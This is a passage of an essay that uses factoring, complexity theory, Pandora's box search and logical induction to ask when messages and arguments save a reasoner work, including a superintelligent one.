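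A faster reasoner also reads faster. Suppose a reasoner does everything f times as fast, so that computing the digit costs it 12/f and reading and checking the pointer costs it k/f. If it would compute the digit when left alone, U is 10 − 12/f, and the pointer is worth

s(12/f) − k/f = (12s − k)/f

Greater speed reduces the net gain from checking a pointer but never changes its sign. A pointer with a 50 per cent chance of being sound is worth checking if k is less than 6, whether f is 2 or 2 million. This assumes that a second of thought costs the same at any speed. A fast reasoner can do more with a second, so each second may cost it more, and its costs may fall by less than its thinking time.

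#### Where the assumptions fail

The formula compares the pointer with the reasoner's *best* unaided course, which the reasoner may not take. A bettor might have learned years ago that remote digits are too expensive to compute, and might still guess, expecting to win £1, even though the cost has fallen to £0.10. A certain, free pointer is worth £9 to this bettor, and a reminder to check the current price of computing is worth £8.90, after paying for the computation. This is one way the regress problem matters in practice, since a reasoner that relies on simple rules about when to think will sometimes skip a computation worth doing.

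Even a small k can be decisive when there is a lot to read. Halpern and colleagues consider an agent who has to guess whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1 from a series of signals, each of which is more likely right than wrong and takes a little effort to absorb. If each signal is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority of three is right about 78 per cent of the time, and the majority of five about 84. At some point the expected benefit of another signal is too small to justify the effort, and a rational agent ignores the rest. Their example concerns evidence rather than arguments, but a reader with thousands of human essays on the same question would have a similar reason to stop early, and could stop before reaching the one that contains the missing step.

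The assumption most likely to fail in Savage's own case is that checking reveals soundness. If a message gives only the digit, 7, the bettor can check it by computing the digit, but then k is the full £12 and the message saves nothing. If the bettor instead trusts the message, and it is right with probability s, betting on 7 is worth 10s and the message is worth 10s − U. At s = 0.9, a bettor who would otherwise guess gains £8. A bettor who can compute the digit for £0.10 is £0.90 worse off by trusting the message, and gains from trusting it only if it is more than 99 per cent reliable. A fast reasoner therefore has little use for bare assertions from people who are sometimes wrong.

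Accepting an argument doesn't require the same trust. Schwarz's daughter could check each step of the digit-sum rule instead of taking her father's word for it, and a reader who finds a bad step can discard the argument and go back to U. How much this helps depends on how much easier it is to check an argument than to find it. A proof that a remote digit of pi is 7 might be as long as the computation, whereas a factor of a large number can take years to find but only one division to check.

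## The factors of a large number and the gap between finding and checking

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 as prime. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it is not, but according to ProofWiki's *Mathematician:Nelson*, its factors remained unknown.

A theorem of Fermat's can show that a number has factors without revealing any of them. If n is prime and doesn't divide a, then aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For n = 15 and a = 2, the power is 2¹⁴ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15, so 15 can't be prime. The calculation never uses the factors 3 and 5. Lucas used a more specialised test of the same general kind.

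The American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole supplied the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 at a meeting in New York in October 1903. According to the Mathematical Association of America, he did not speak. He worked out the value of 2⁶⁷ − 1, then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287, and got 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 both times.

When the mathematician Eric Temple Bell asked Cole in 1911 how long the factorization had taken, Cole supposedly answered "three years of Sundays". The story may not be reliable. Corry's account in *Hunting Prime Numbers* comes from a book that Bell published in 1951, nearly half a century after the lecture. In his notes in *How Cole factored 2^67*, shreevatsa puts question marks beside both the Sundays and the applause that supposedly followed the lecture.

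Finding the factors was far harder than checking them. Multiplying the two numbers by hand takes 9 × 12 = 108 single-digit multiplications and some addition. Finding the smaller factor by trying every odd number in turn would take about 97 million divisions. Cole had better methods. He used quadratic remainders, according to MacTutor's *Frank Nelson Cole*. Suppose some square leaves remainder r when divided by N. Every prime factor of N must then divide the difference between that square and r, and for a typical r only about half of all primes can divide a number of that form. Each such remainder therefore rules out about half of the remaining candidates.

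Anyone who understood multiplication could in principle have derived the factors at any time since 1644. A logically omniscient listener would have learned nothing from Cole, but his actual audience learned something that none of them had managed to work out, and they could check it within an hour without trusting him.

### What mathematicians have proved about the gap

A witness is an object, such as a factor of a number, that makes a claim quick to check even if it was slow to find. Computer scientists use witnesses to define one of two famous classes of problems:

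- **P** contains the yes-or-no problems that some program can always answer in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³ for an input of n symbols.
- **NP** contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a reasonably short witness, and a program can check it within that kind of bound. No proposed witness passes the check if the true answer is "no".

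"Does N have a factor between 2 and k?" is an NP problem, and the factor is the witness. A program that could always answer such questions quickly could also find the factors quickly, by repeatedly halving the range that must contain the smallest one. The input length is the number of digits in N, not N itself. Trying every possible divisor of an n-digit number can take about 10^(n/2) steps, which grows faster than any fixed power of n.

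Every problem in P is also in NP, because a program that can find the answer doesn't need a witness. Whether the two classes are the same is an open question. Mathematicians have proved that some problems take exponential time however clever the program is, but nobody has shown that any NP problem is one of them. They also don't know whether factoring is in P. Lucas's question, whether a number is prime, has been known to be in P since 2002, when three Indian computer scientists published a fast general test, but the test doesn't produce factors.

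Most specialists believe that P and NP differ, but recent results have not settled the question. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, called VP and VNP, differ. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* notes that this does not prove P ≠ NP. A week later, The Block's *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026) quoted financial analysts who still described P versus NP as unsolved. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that factoring is hard, because factoring could be easy while other NP problems are hard.

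If P did equal NP, the consequences would go well beyond factoring. РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* mentions computing, optimisation and cryptography, but the consequence for mathematical argument is more relevant here. Whether a claim has a proof of at most n symbols in a given formal system is an NP problem, with the proof itself as the witness. If P = NP, some program could find any such proof in time bounded by a fixed power of n. This would greatly strengthen version C of the redundancy objection, that rederivation takes almost no effort, at least in mathematics. But the power could be large. If the bound were n¹⁰⁰, finding a proof of 1,000 symbols could take 10³⁰⁰ steps, and a reader would still benefit greatly from being given the proof.

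#### What this means for logical omniscience

Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that how efficiently something can be computed is a philosophical question as well as a practical one. He thinks studying efficiency gives a new perspective on problems such as logical omniscience. The phrase "derivable in principle" ignores efficiency. It applies equally to the product of Cole's two numbers and to the factors of that product, although multiplying the numbers takes minutes and finding the factors may have taken years.

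A theory of knowledge can account for the difference between finding factors and checking them. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, by Halpern and Pucella, compares four approaches, including algorithmic knowledge, in which agents know what their own algorithms can work out. If we also limit the time, a competent schoolteacher in 1902 knew the product of any two nine-digit numbers, in the sense that they could work it out on request, but did not know the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1.

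P and NP are defined by how work grows as inputs get larger, not by how much work any single input takes, so they can't be used to set the time limit. Whether a particular reasoner would benefit from a particular message depends on how much work it would need without the message, using the methods it actually has.

### How much a hint can save

In 1973, Leonid Levin, one of the founders of the theory of NP problems, described a method that can find a witness whenever some program can, without any insight into the problem. The method runs every possible program in parallel and gives each program l bits long a share of about 2⁻ˡ of the available time. (No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the shares from adding up to more than 1.) Each time a program outputs something, the method checks whether it is a witness and stops if it is.

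Suppose a program l bits long would find and check the witness in t steps. Because that program receives only a share of 2⁻ˡ of the time, Levin's search needs about

2ˡ × t steps.

Now suppose somebody reveals the first k bits of the program. The searcher can ignore every program that begins differently, and the cost falls to about

2ˡ⁻ᵏ × t steps.

Each correct bit halves the search, so 40 bits cut it by a factor of 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹². Conversely, each additional bit of security doubles the effort of breaking an encryption scheme by brute force, as Cook explains in *New RSA number factored*.

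If the program is 100 bits long and runs for one second, the unaided search takes about 4 × 10²² years. With 40 bits of help it takes about 37 billion years, and with 80 bits it takes 12 days. A hint can therefore shorten the search enormously, as the 40-bit hint does, and still leave it too long to finish in practice.

If P = NP, Levin's search is already a fast method of finding witnesses, in the sense that its running time on solvable problems grows only as a fixed power of the input's length. But the factor 2ˡ could still make it too slow to use. If the shortest good program had 1,000 bits, the factor would be about 10³⁰¹. A 125-character message giving the program would remove that factor.

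The hint has to be correct, since even one wrong bit sends the searcher into a set of programs that may not contain the right one. But a cautious searcher can spend half its time following the hint and half searching as before. This takes twice as long as fully trusting a good hint or ignoring a bad one, which is a small delay when the hint could make the search a trillion times faster.

#### Why a good searcher needs less help

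Most real reasoners spend more time on approaches that look promising. If a reasoner already spends a share q of its effort on the right approach, it finds the witness in about t/q steps, so a hint that identifies the approach can speed it up by a factor of at most 1/q. With q = 1/8, the hint saves at most three bits, a factor of eight, even if it would have saved a blind searcher 40 bits.

One factor of Cole's number, 193,707,721, ends in 001 in binary. Given those three digits as a hint, a searcher who knew nothing else about the factor could rule out seven-eighths of the candidates. But a theorem about numbers like 2⁶⁷ − 1 implies that every prime factor leaves a remainder of 1 or 7 when divided by 8, so its binary form ends in 001 or 111. A searcher who knew the theorem could use the hint to rule out only half of the remaining candidates. A related theorem requires the factors to have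 the form 134k + 1. With both theorems, a searcher could reduce the 97 million odd numbers up to this factor to about 720,000 without any help.

Better methods can make a hint worthless in another way. The number field sieve, the best method known for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers, looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of N, the number to be factored, rather than trying candidate factors. For example, 91 = 10² − 3² = (10 − 3) × (10 + 3) = 7 × 13. Suppose N has two factors of about 431 bits each. Knowing the first 40 bits of one factor would make a search through candidate factors a trillion times shorter, but still impossibly long. Nobody knows how to use those 40 bits to make the sieve noticeably faster.

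A reasoner with good heuristics can still benefit from a hint when its heuristics are wrong about a particular question. The benefit depends on how unlikely the reasoner itself thought the right approach was. If it gives that approach only a millionth of its time because similar approaches have failed before, the hint can cut the search time by a factor of a million.

### Logical depth

A large number already determines its factors, so someone who has the number gains no information from being told one. The physicist and information theorist Charles Bennett proposed in 1988 that a message's value lies in the work that its originator has probably done and its receiver does not have to repeat, rather than in the amount of information it contains. A record of random coin tosses, for example, contains plenty of information but is usually useless. An almanac that lists the positions of the planets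 for every day of a century contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner a great deal of calculation.

Bennett (2013), in *Computation and Civilization*, uses the phrase "the irony of inscrutability" for the opposite situation, in which someone has the information but can't use it because their computing abilities are limited.

Bennett made the idea precise with a quantity called logical depth. Roughly, the depth of a string of symbols is the time that its shortest program takes to print it. The formal definition also admits programs a few bits longer than the shortest and takes the fastest of them, so that depth does not depend on one unusually slow program. A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A million random digits are also shallow, because their shortest program contains the digits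 and copies them out. A string is deep only if it has a short description and every program close to that length takes a long time to print it. In *Complexity in the Universe*, he applies the same idea to physical systems and describes complex states as those that would be implausible except as the result of a long history.

Cole's smaller factor is too short to be deep by Bennett's definition. It fits in 28 bits, and a program that calculates it would be longer than one that prints it. A long table of factors of many such numbers could be deep, because a short factoring program could generate it but would take a long time. Bennett's proposal about the value of messages fits Cole's factor better than his definition of depth does.

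Depth is also a property of the string, whereas the work a message saves depends on who reads it. A reader who already has a fast factoring program avoids much of the work that a shorter, slower program would have done. The amount of work also doesn't measure importance, since the factors of a randomly chosen large number may take years to find and be of no use to anybody.

### From Cole's number to the RSA records

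Being told Cole's factors now saves anyone with a computer almost no work. ThatsMaths' *Lecture sans paroles* (2016) reports that the mathematics program Mathematica finds them almost instantly and that another program, Sage, takes a split second. The factors and the multiplication that checks them are the same as in 1903, but finding the factors now takes less than a second instead of perhaps years.

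Factoring larger numbers still takes work. RSA, an encryption system from 1977, relies on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large primes. In 1991 the company its inventors had founded published a list of such products as a challenge. Paderborn University's program *cuda-mpqs* factors the 100-digit number on the list, RSA-100, in 51 seconds on one data-centre graphics processor (GPU). The 155-digit number took it about 700 GPU-hours.

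The largest of these numbers with publicly known factors is RSA-896, which has 896 binary digits. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI* reports that Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced its factorisation in September 2026. The computation ran for ten days on up to 2,048 GPUs and used about 30 GPU-years. Anthropic's model Claude helped adapt existing sieve software to run on GPUs, but Weis did not claim any significant improvement in the underlying algorithm.

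Earlier the same month, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition had factored RSA-260, a number with 260 decimal digits, or 862 bits. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* puts the computation at about 4,900 GPU-days, or roughly $414,000. The previous record in the challenge, RSA-250, was announced in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). It took the equivalent of 2,700 years of work by a single processor core, spread over tens of thousands of machines.

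| Number | Binary digits | Work needed to find the factors |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁶⁷ − 1 | 67 | Less than a second on an ordinary computer |
| RSA-100 | 330 | 51 seconds on one GPU |
| RSA-155 | 512 | About 700 GPU-hours |
| RSA-260 | 862 | About 13 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 | About 30 GPU-years |
| A typical modern RSA key | 2,048 | About 10¹⁰ times as much as RSA-260 (Cook's estimate) |

The GPUs were not all the same type, so the rows are only roughly comparable. In every row, though, a reader who receives the factors can check them with one multiplication, which takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second. The term for checking in the formula for a pointer's value is therefore close to zero, and the reader doesn't have to trust the sender.

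Suppose a reasoner runs the same methods a million times faster than one of these GPUs. It could factor RSA-896 in about 16 minutes, so a message containing the factors would save it 16 minutes. A 2,048-bit key would still take it more than 100,000 years. The reason is the way the sieve's running time grows. Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025), in *Quantum Woof*, describe it as faster than any polynomial but slower than any exponential. For a number N it is roughly

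exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this formula, a reasoner that can just factor an 862-bit number could factor one of only about 1,400 bits if it became a million times faster. Greater speed therefore only modestly raises the size at which a witness becomes valuable.

A better algorithm could push it back much further. In November 2026, rumours circulated that OpenAI or Anthropic had found a way to factor in polynomial time. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reports that neither company had published such a method, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* reports that the Anthropic paper that appeared on 30 November did not concern RSA. Still, no theorem rules out such an algorithm, and a superintelligence might find one.

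In 1994, Peter Shor published an algorithm that lets a quantum computer factor numbers in polynomial time. The difficulty is building a suitable machine. Gutmann and Neuhaus explain that an attempt to factor 35 with Shor's algorithm failed because the computation became too noisy. But Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Pinnacle Architecture* that fewer than 100,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, would be enough to factor a 2,048-bit number if the hardware met their assumptions. Aaronson, in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, calls this serious work and finds the claim plausible, though he had not verified the details. For a reasoner with such a machine, the factors of a 2,048-bit number could become as easy to find as Cole's.

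### Arguments without a witness

Factoring is an unusually favourable case for the sender of a message, because the answer is short and the reader can check it without knowing anything about the sender or how the sender found it. A few philosophical arguments come close. Russell wrote to Frege about a single class, the class of all classes that are not members of themselves, and Frege could confirm for himself that it led to a contradiction. Readers can often check counterexamples to general claims in the same way.

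Most strategic arguments are different, because showing that a plan is good usually requires showing that it works whatever the other parties do. In the earlier chess example, the opponent can learn the key bishop move from a single sentence, but must consider every possible reply to confirm that it forces mate. That is easy for a mate in two, but a ten-turn plan with 30 possible replies at each turn has about 600 trillion sequences of replies. Sometimes a short argument covers all of them at once, but such an argument may not exist.

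Moral arguments pose a further problem because people disagree about what would count as checking them. A reader can test whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but no calculation like Cole's multiplication will show that a premise such as "it is wrong to destroy a civilisation for a small gain" is true. Writing the argument in a formal language would help only with testing the inference. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes a similar limit even in mathematics. The proof-checking program Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statements in its formal files, but not that those statements capture everything the accompanying paper claims.

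## Boxes with unknown contents and the choice of what to think about

Cole had chosen his number before he started looking for its factors, but a reasoner with many open questions also has to decide which to think about, without knowing what the answers will be worth. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a simple version of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). A searcher, whom he calls Pandora, has a row of closed boxes. She knows what each box costs to open and how likely each possible prize is, but she has to pay to see which prize is inside. She can stop at any point and keep one prize from the boxes she has opened.

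His example is a research department that could develop either of two technologies, alpha and omega, and would use only one of them. This version leaves out the delays and interest that he includes. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. The department does better on average to start with omega, although most people would start with alpha, because developing only alpha would gain 62.5 on average and developing only omega would gain 28. Starting with omega, and turning to alpha only if omega fails, yields 78 on average, whereas starting with alpha yields at most 75. The difference arises because omega succeeds one time in five, and the department then doesn't have to spend 15 on alpha.

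### The reservation value

Weitzman gives each box a reservation value z. If c is the cost of opening the box and X is the prize, z is the number for which

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the prize exceeds z, counting any smaller prize as zero. If Pandora already holds a prize worth exactly z, opening the box gains her as much on average as it costs. For omega, 0.2 × (240 − z) = 20, so z is 140. For alpha, 0.5 × (100 − z) = 15, so z is 70. The optimal policy has two parts:

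- Open the boxes in descending order of z.
- Stop when the best prize in hand exceeds the z of every closed box.

It is surprising that such a simple rule works, because each box's z depends only on that box and not on the others Pandora might open later. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) describes a proof that is easier to follow than Weitzman's and can be told as a story about an investor. The investor pays for every box Pandora opens and, in return, takes the part of any prize she keeps that exceeds that box's z. By the definition of z, the investor breaks even on average if Pandora keeps every prize that exceeds its box's z, and loses money on average if she ever passes one up. So on average the deal can't leave her worse off than paying the costs herself. Under the deal, the most she can get from any box is the prize or z, whichever is smaller. Her total can't exceed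 the largest of these capped prizes, so no policy can do better on average than the average of that largest capped prize.

Weitzman's rule achieves it. Once Pandora finds a prize above its box's z, that prize also exceeds every remaining z, so she stops and keeps it, and the investor breaks even. She also opens every box whose capped prize could be larger than what she ends up with.

The proof assumes that the prizes are independent, that Pandora can go back to an earlier prize, that there is no deadline, and that no new boxes turn up during the search. Weitzman warns that his rule doesn't generalise easily beyond these conditions. Lines of thought often break the independence assumption, since working on one problem can show that another is hopeless.

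### A pointer to an unlikely idea

Suppose a reasoner can pursue two lines of thought. Box A costs 1 and holds 10 with probability 0.5. Box B costs 1 and holds 100 with probability 0.01. For boxes that hold either a prize R, with probability p, or nothing, Weitzman's equation reduces to

z = R − c/p

Box A therefore has a z of 10 − 2 = 8, and box B has a z of 100 − 100 = 0. The reasoner opens A, and once it has anything of value, opening B is never worthwhile. If a pointer raises the probability that B holds its prize to 0.1, B's z rises to 100 − 10 = 90, and the reasoner opens B first.

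A message could have the same effect on the order by lowering the cost. If someone writes the argument out, so that following it costs 0.1 instead of 1, B's z is also 90, even though its probability is still 0.01. But z determines only the order of the search, not how much it will yield.

| What the reasoner has | Cost of B | Probability of B's prize | z of B | Average payoff of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
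| No message | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 4 |
| A pointer | 1 | 0.1 | 90 | 12.6 |
| The argument written out | 0.1 | 0.01 | 90 | 4.86 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 99 | 13.5 |

In this example, learning that a line of thought is promising is much more useful than having someone do nine-tenths of the work on it. But the pointer's gain is 8.6 only if 0.1 is the right probability.

#### When to believe a stranger

Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.1 multiplies the odds by 11, from 1:99 to 1:9. By Bayes' rule, the reasoner should make this change only if the stranger was 11 times as likely to send the message when B holds the prize as when it doesn't. A stranger who recommends 55 per cent of the good ideas they come across and 5 per cent of the bad ones meets that standard. One who recommends whatever suits them, good or bad, gives the reasoner no reason to change the probability.

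A weaker message would also put B ahead of A, because B started on the borderline. B's z passes 8 once the probability that B is good exceeds 1/92, which requires a message only 1.09 times as likely if B is good as if it is not. If B had started at a probability of one in a million, the ratio would have to be about 11,000.

It is hard to see where a stranger would get a ratio like that. *Optimal Search and Discovery* (2019), a study of how consumers find products, mentions one possibility. If firms with better products gain more from being found first, they will put more effort into marketing, so that effort is a sign of quality. But anyone can post a letter at almost no cost. I think a stranger would do better to include something the reader can check without trusting them, such as a surprising first step.

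A reader could also act on the conclusion without checking it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, finds that letting a searcher take a box unopened can change both the best order for opening boxes and the best time to stop. If A is the only box and the reader has no fallback, taking it unopened is worth 5 on average and opening it first is worth only 4. A better fallback gives the reader more reason to check, because it can discard an empty box and keep the fallback. With a fallback worth 3, opening A first is worth 5.5.

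#### Misleading pointers

If the stranger is wrong and B is empty, a reasoner who opens it first wastes 1 and then opens A, so its average payoff falls from 4 to 3. A false warning can do much more damage. If B has a 0.1 chance of holding the prize and somebody persuades the reasoner that the chance is only 0.01, the reasoner leaves it closed and loses 8.6 on average.

*Contextual Pandora's Box* (2022) proves a limit on such losses. Each box has an opening cost at which the searcher's mistaken z would have been correct. The total loss can't exceed the sum, over all boxes, of the differences between that cost and the actual one. When B is empty, a z of 90 would be correct only at a cost of zero, so the limit is 1. When the warning is false, a z of 0 would be correct at a cost of 10, so the limit is 9.

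Small losses can still add up. Banihashem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pandora with Inaccurate Priors*, find that the loss from wrong beliefs is at most proportional to the number of boxes times the largest error about any one box. This bound is reassuring for ten boxes but not for a million. A reader who trusted a thousand letters, each recommending a different empty box, could lose 1,000.

Even a true pointer can hurt a reasoner who is short of time. Suppose it correctly raises B's probability to 0.02. B's z becomes 50, so the rule puts B first. If there is time for only one box, the reasoner would do better to ignore the rule and open A, which is worth 4 on average, while B is worth 1. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (2026) shows that Weitzman's order can do arbitrarily badly with deadlines, because it favours rare, large prizes.

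### Boxes that are not on the list

Box B was at least in the ranking, so an easier way of opening it, or a run of failures with other boxes, could have moved it to the top without any message. But a reasoner can't rank a box it has never thought of, just as the person stuck on Elga and Rayo's puzzle could not decide to attend to "dreamt".

Bayes' rule doesn't help here either, since it only adjusts probabilities that a reasoner already has. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) extend the usual theory to people who become aware of new possibilities, and they separate two kinds of discovery. A person may learn of an action or an outcome they had never considered, which adds to the possibilities in their picture of the world. Or they may already know of both the action and the outcome but discover that the action can lead to the outcome, which they had treated as impossible.

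Their rule for new possibilities keeps the ratios between the old probabilities the same. A detective gives the butler a probability of 0.6 and the cook 0.4, and then learns that the house also has a gardener. If she gives the gardener 0.2, she should reduce the other two to 0.48 and 0.32, which keeps them at 3 to 2. The rule doesn't determine how much she should give the gardener. It also looks wrong if the discovery affects the old suspects unequally, for instance if the gardener is the cook's brother and could have lent her a key. New arguments often do affect existing conclusions unequally, so I doubt the rule can be a general account of how to respond to them.

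People can also suspect that they have missed something without knowing what it is. Karni and Vierø (2014) model this as a belief about how likely one is to discover unknown consequences. *Optimal Search and Discovery* treats looking for new options as an action with its own cost and reservation value. The consumer incurs one cost to become aware of a product and another to inspect it. At each point, the best policy is to choose whichever of buying, inspecting or looking for more products has the highest value. A consumer who buys early may never hear of a product they would have liked far better.

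Suppose that one new question in a thousand is as good as B with the pointer, that the rest are worthless, and that the reasoner can tell which is which as soon as it thinks of them. The good question is worth 9 on average after subtracting the effort of opening it. With nothing in hand, the reasoner should look for new questions only if thinking of each one takes effort worth less than 9/1,000 = 0.009. If each takes 0.01, the reasoner never looks, and so never finds a question it would have ranked first. A message that names the question removes this effort completely. The 2023 appeal closes with a request that its reader look for better reasons, but it doesn't name anything to find.

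*Optimal Search and Discovery* also shows that if a consumer finds products one at a time and there are enough of them, lowering the cost of discovery helps more than lowering the cost of inspection by the same amount. When a reader has very many possible questions, this favours naming an unusual question over working out the answer to a familiar one.

### Scarce attention

Messages also use up their readers' attention. Herbert Simon made this point about information in general in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), and concluded that a world rich in information is short of attention. Most of the burden of a message therefore falls on the reader, not the sender. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes Simon's test that a new office or computer helps the rest of an organisation only if it takes in more information than it gives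 out. By the same test, a message saves its reader attention only if reading it takes less thinking than it replaces.

Simon also had a rule from his father, "Never sign in the presence of a salesman." Some people can produce arguments faster than we can refute them, and we don't find the flaw until the next day. The rule gives us time to look for it. A very fast reader would need much less time, so it could safely listen to many more salesmen.

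Christopher Sims's *Implications of rational inattention* (2003) models limited attention mathematically by treating a person as a communication channel that can carry only so many bits from what they observe to what they do. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) reviews the theory that grew out of this. In that theory, all the information is available but processing it takes effort, so the agent chooses what to think about. The standard version subtracts a fixed amount of utility for each bit by which the agent expects to reduce its uncertainty.

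Agents of this kind often consider only a few options and ignore the rest. Suppose an agent must choose between a certain 10 and an option that pays 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. By the conditions in the review, an agent who pays 20 per bit of information never looks into the second option. It starts to if the price falls below about 18, or if a message raises the probability to 0.1. So a small change in either can have a large effect on what an agent considers. But the agent has to know that an option exists, and how likely it is to pay, before it can sensibly ignore it. The theory explains why a reasoner might skip box B, but it doesn't cover boxes missing from the reasoner's list.

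### Whether a superintelligence opens every box

Someone could object that this applies only when opening boxes has a significant cost, and that a superintelligence would simply open them all. That is right for a fixed list of boxes. If opening B costs a millionth as much as before, its z is 99.9999 even at a probability of 0.01. The reasoner opens B first without any pointer, so the pointer adds nothing.

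The list isn't fixed, though. Weitzman later argued in *Recombinant Growth* (1998) that growth depends less on our ability to produce new ideas than on our ability to process the huge number of possible ones. The economist Charles Jones compares ideas to recipes. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2ᴺ recipes, so each new ingredient doubles the number to test. A reasoner that becomes a million times faster can therefore test every recipe from a list with only about 20 more ingredients than before, since 2²⁰ is about a million.

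A good reasoner wouldn't test the recipes one by one, but then the claim is that a superintelligence ranks the boxes well, not that it opens them all. High stakes help with the ranking less than one might expect. A large R raises the z of every line of thought that bears on a decision, so the system will probably think about the decision. But, as Weitzman notes, if all those lines lead to the same R, their order depends only on the probability of success per unit of effort, and the system can still misjudge that.

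The same trade-off appears in the search for new questions. In the example above, that search has a reservation value of 90 − 10d/q, where d is the cost of thinking of a question and q is the share of questions that are good. If greater speed cuts d by a factor of a million, but the system can now think of so many more questions that q falls by the same factor, the reservation value stays the same.

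As in Savage's bet, costs may also fall by less than thinking time does. Suppose a system becomes a million times faster but has a long enough backlog of work that is as valuable per computation as before. Opening B still costs it 1, because it gives up just as much other work. The cost falls only as the system finishes its best projects and the remaining ones are worth less.

People who build AI systems already make choices of this kind. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats each extra answer from a language model as a box that takes computing resources to open, and stops asking for more once an answer scores above a threshold. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026) uses reservation values to choose which model should handle a query. If opening a box took fewer resources, both methods would open more boxes, but they would still leave some closed as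 long as opening one took any resources and the boxes did not run out.

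## A market in unproved theorems and the effect of an early proof

Pandora knew how likely each box was to hold its prize, and a reasoner deciding whether to pursue a line of argument needs a similar probability. But standard probability theory allows only a probability of 0 or 1 that an argument is valid. Research on logical uncertainty concerns what other probabilities a limited reasoner could sensibly use, and how those should change as the reasoner thinks.

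Hacking and others had already proposed letting a reasoner ignore an implication until somebody proves it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, reply that this leaves open what probabilities the reasoner should have in the meantime. A reasoner could eventually become certain of every theorem simply by giving every sentence a probability of 0, listing all possible proofs in order, and raising a sentence to 1 when its proof turns up. But until it had computed the digit in Savage's bet, it would give 0 to all ten possible answers, which wouldn't help the bettor.

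### Prices, proofs and traders

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives a sentence a probability of 0.3 on some day must be willing to buy or sell shares in it for 30 cents that day.

Meanwhile, a program called the deductive process publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n it might publish every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to a community of mathematicians who add machine-checked proofs to a shared database.

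The traders are also programs. Each day they read all the prices so far and place orders. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to choose its orders for day n is bounded by a fixed power of n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, notes that this bound isn't crucial. A stricter one would give a reasoner that runs faster but misses more patterns.

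Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. If the deductive process publishes the theorem on day 20, the trader has spent $10, which is the most it could ever have lost. From then on every share is certain to pay $1, so the trader's profit is $10 on day 20, $500 on day 1,000, and grows without limit. A trader *exploits* a market if its possible losses stay within some fixed amount while its possible gains have no upper limit. A gain or loss is possible on a given day if it occurs under some assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems published so far.

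The logical induction criterion is that **no efficiently computable trader exploits the market**. A reasoner whose prices meet it is called a logical inductor.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose the deductive process publishes "A or B", though neither A nor B has a proof, and a share in A costs 20 cents and a share in B costs 30 cents. A trader can buy ten of each for $5 and be certain that together they are worth at least $10. If prices stayed there, the trader could repeat the purchase indefinitely. The criterion is a weaker version of the usual rule against accepting bets that are certain to lose, because it protects the reasoner only against betting strategies that an efficient program could carry out, and only against unlimited losses.

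Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm gives each trader a budget and combines a growing number of traders into a single trading firm. On day n it searches for prices at which the firm's orders for that day can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The firm's total gain can then never exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1. Suitable prices always exist because traders must respond gradually to price changes. If a trader would buy at 40 cents and sell at 60, it does neither at some price in between.

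### What the criterion guarantees

The first guarantee is that the price of each sentence converges to a single value as the days pass. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 forever, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high one. The trader would gain at least 20 cents each time and never hold more than one share, so it would exploit the market.

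The limiting prices are also coherent. Every theorem's price tends to 1, and every refutable sentence's price tends to 0. If A and B can't both be true, the limiting price of "A or B" is the sum of their limiting prices. A logical inductor that had run forever would therefore be logically omniscient about its theory, but on any actual day it may be very far from that. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues describe gives a price above zero to only finitely many sentences each day, so it gives 0 to infinitely many theorems.

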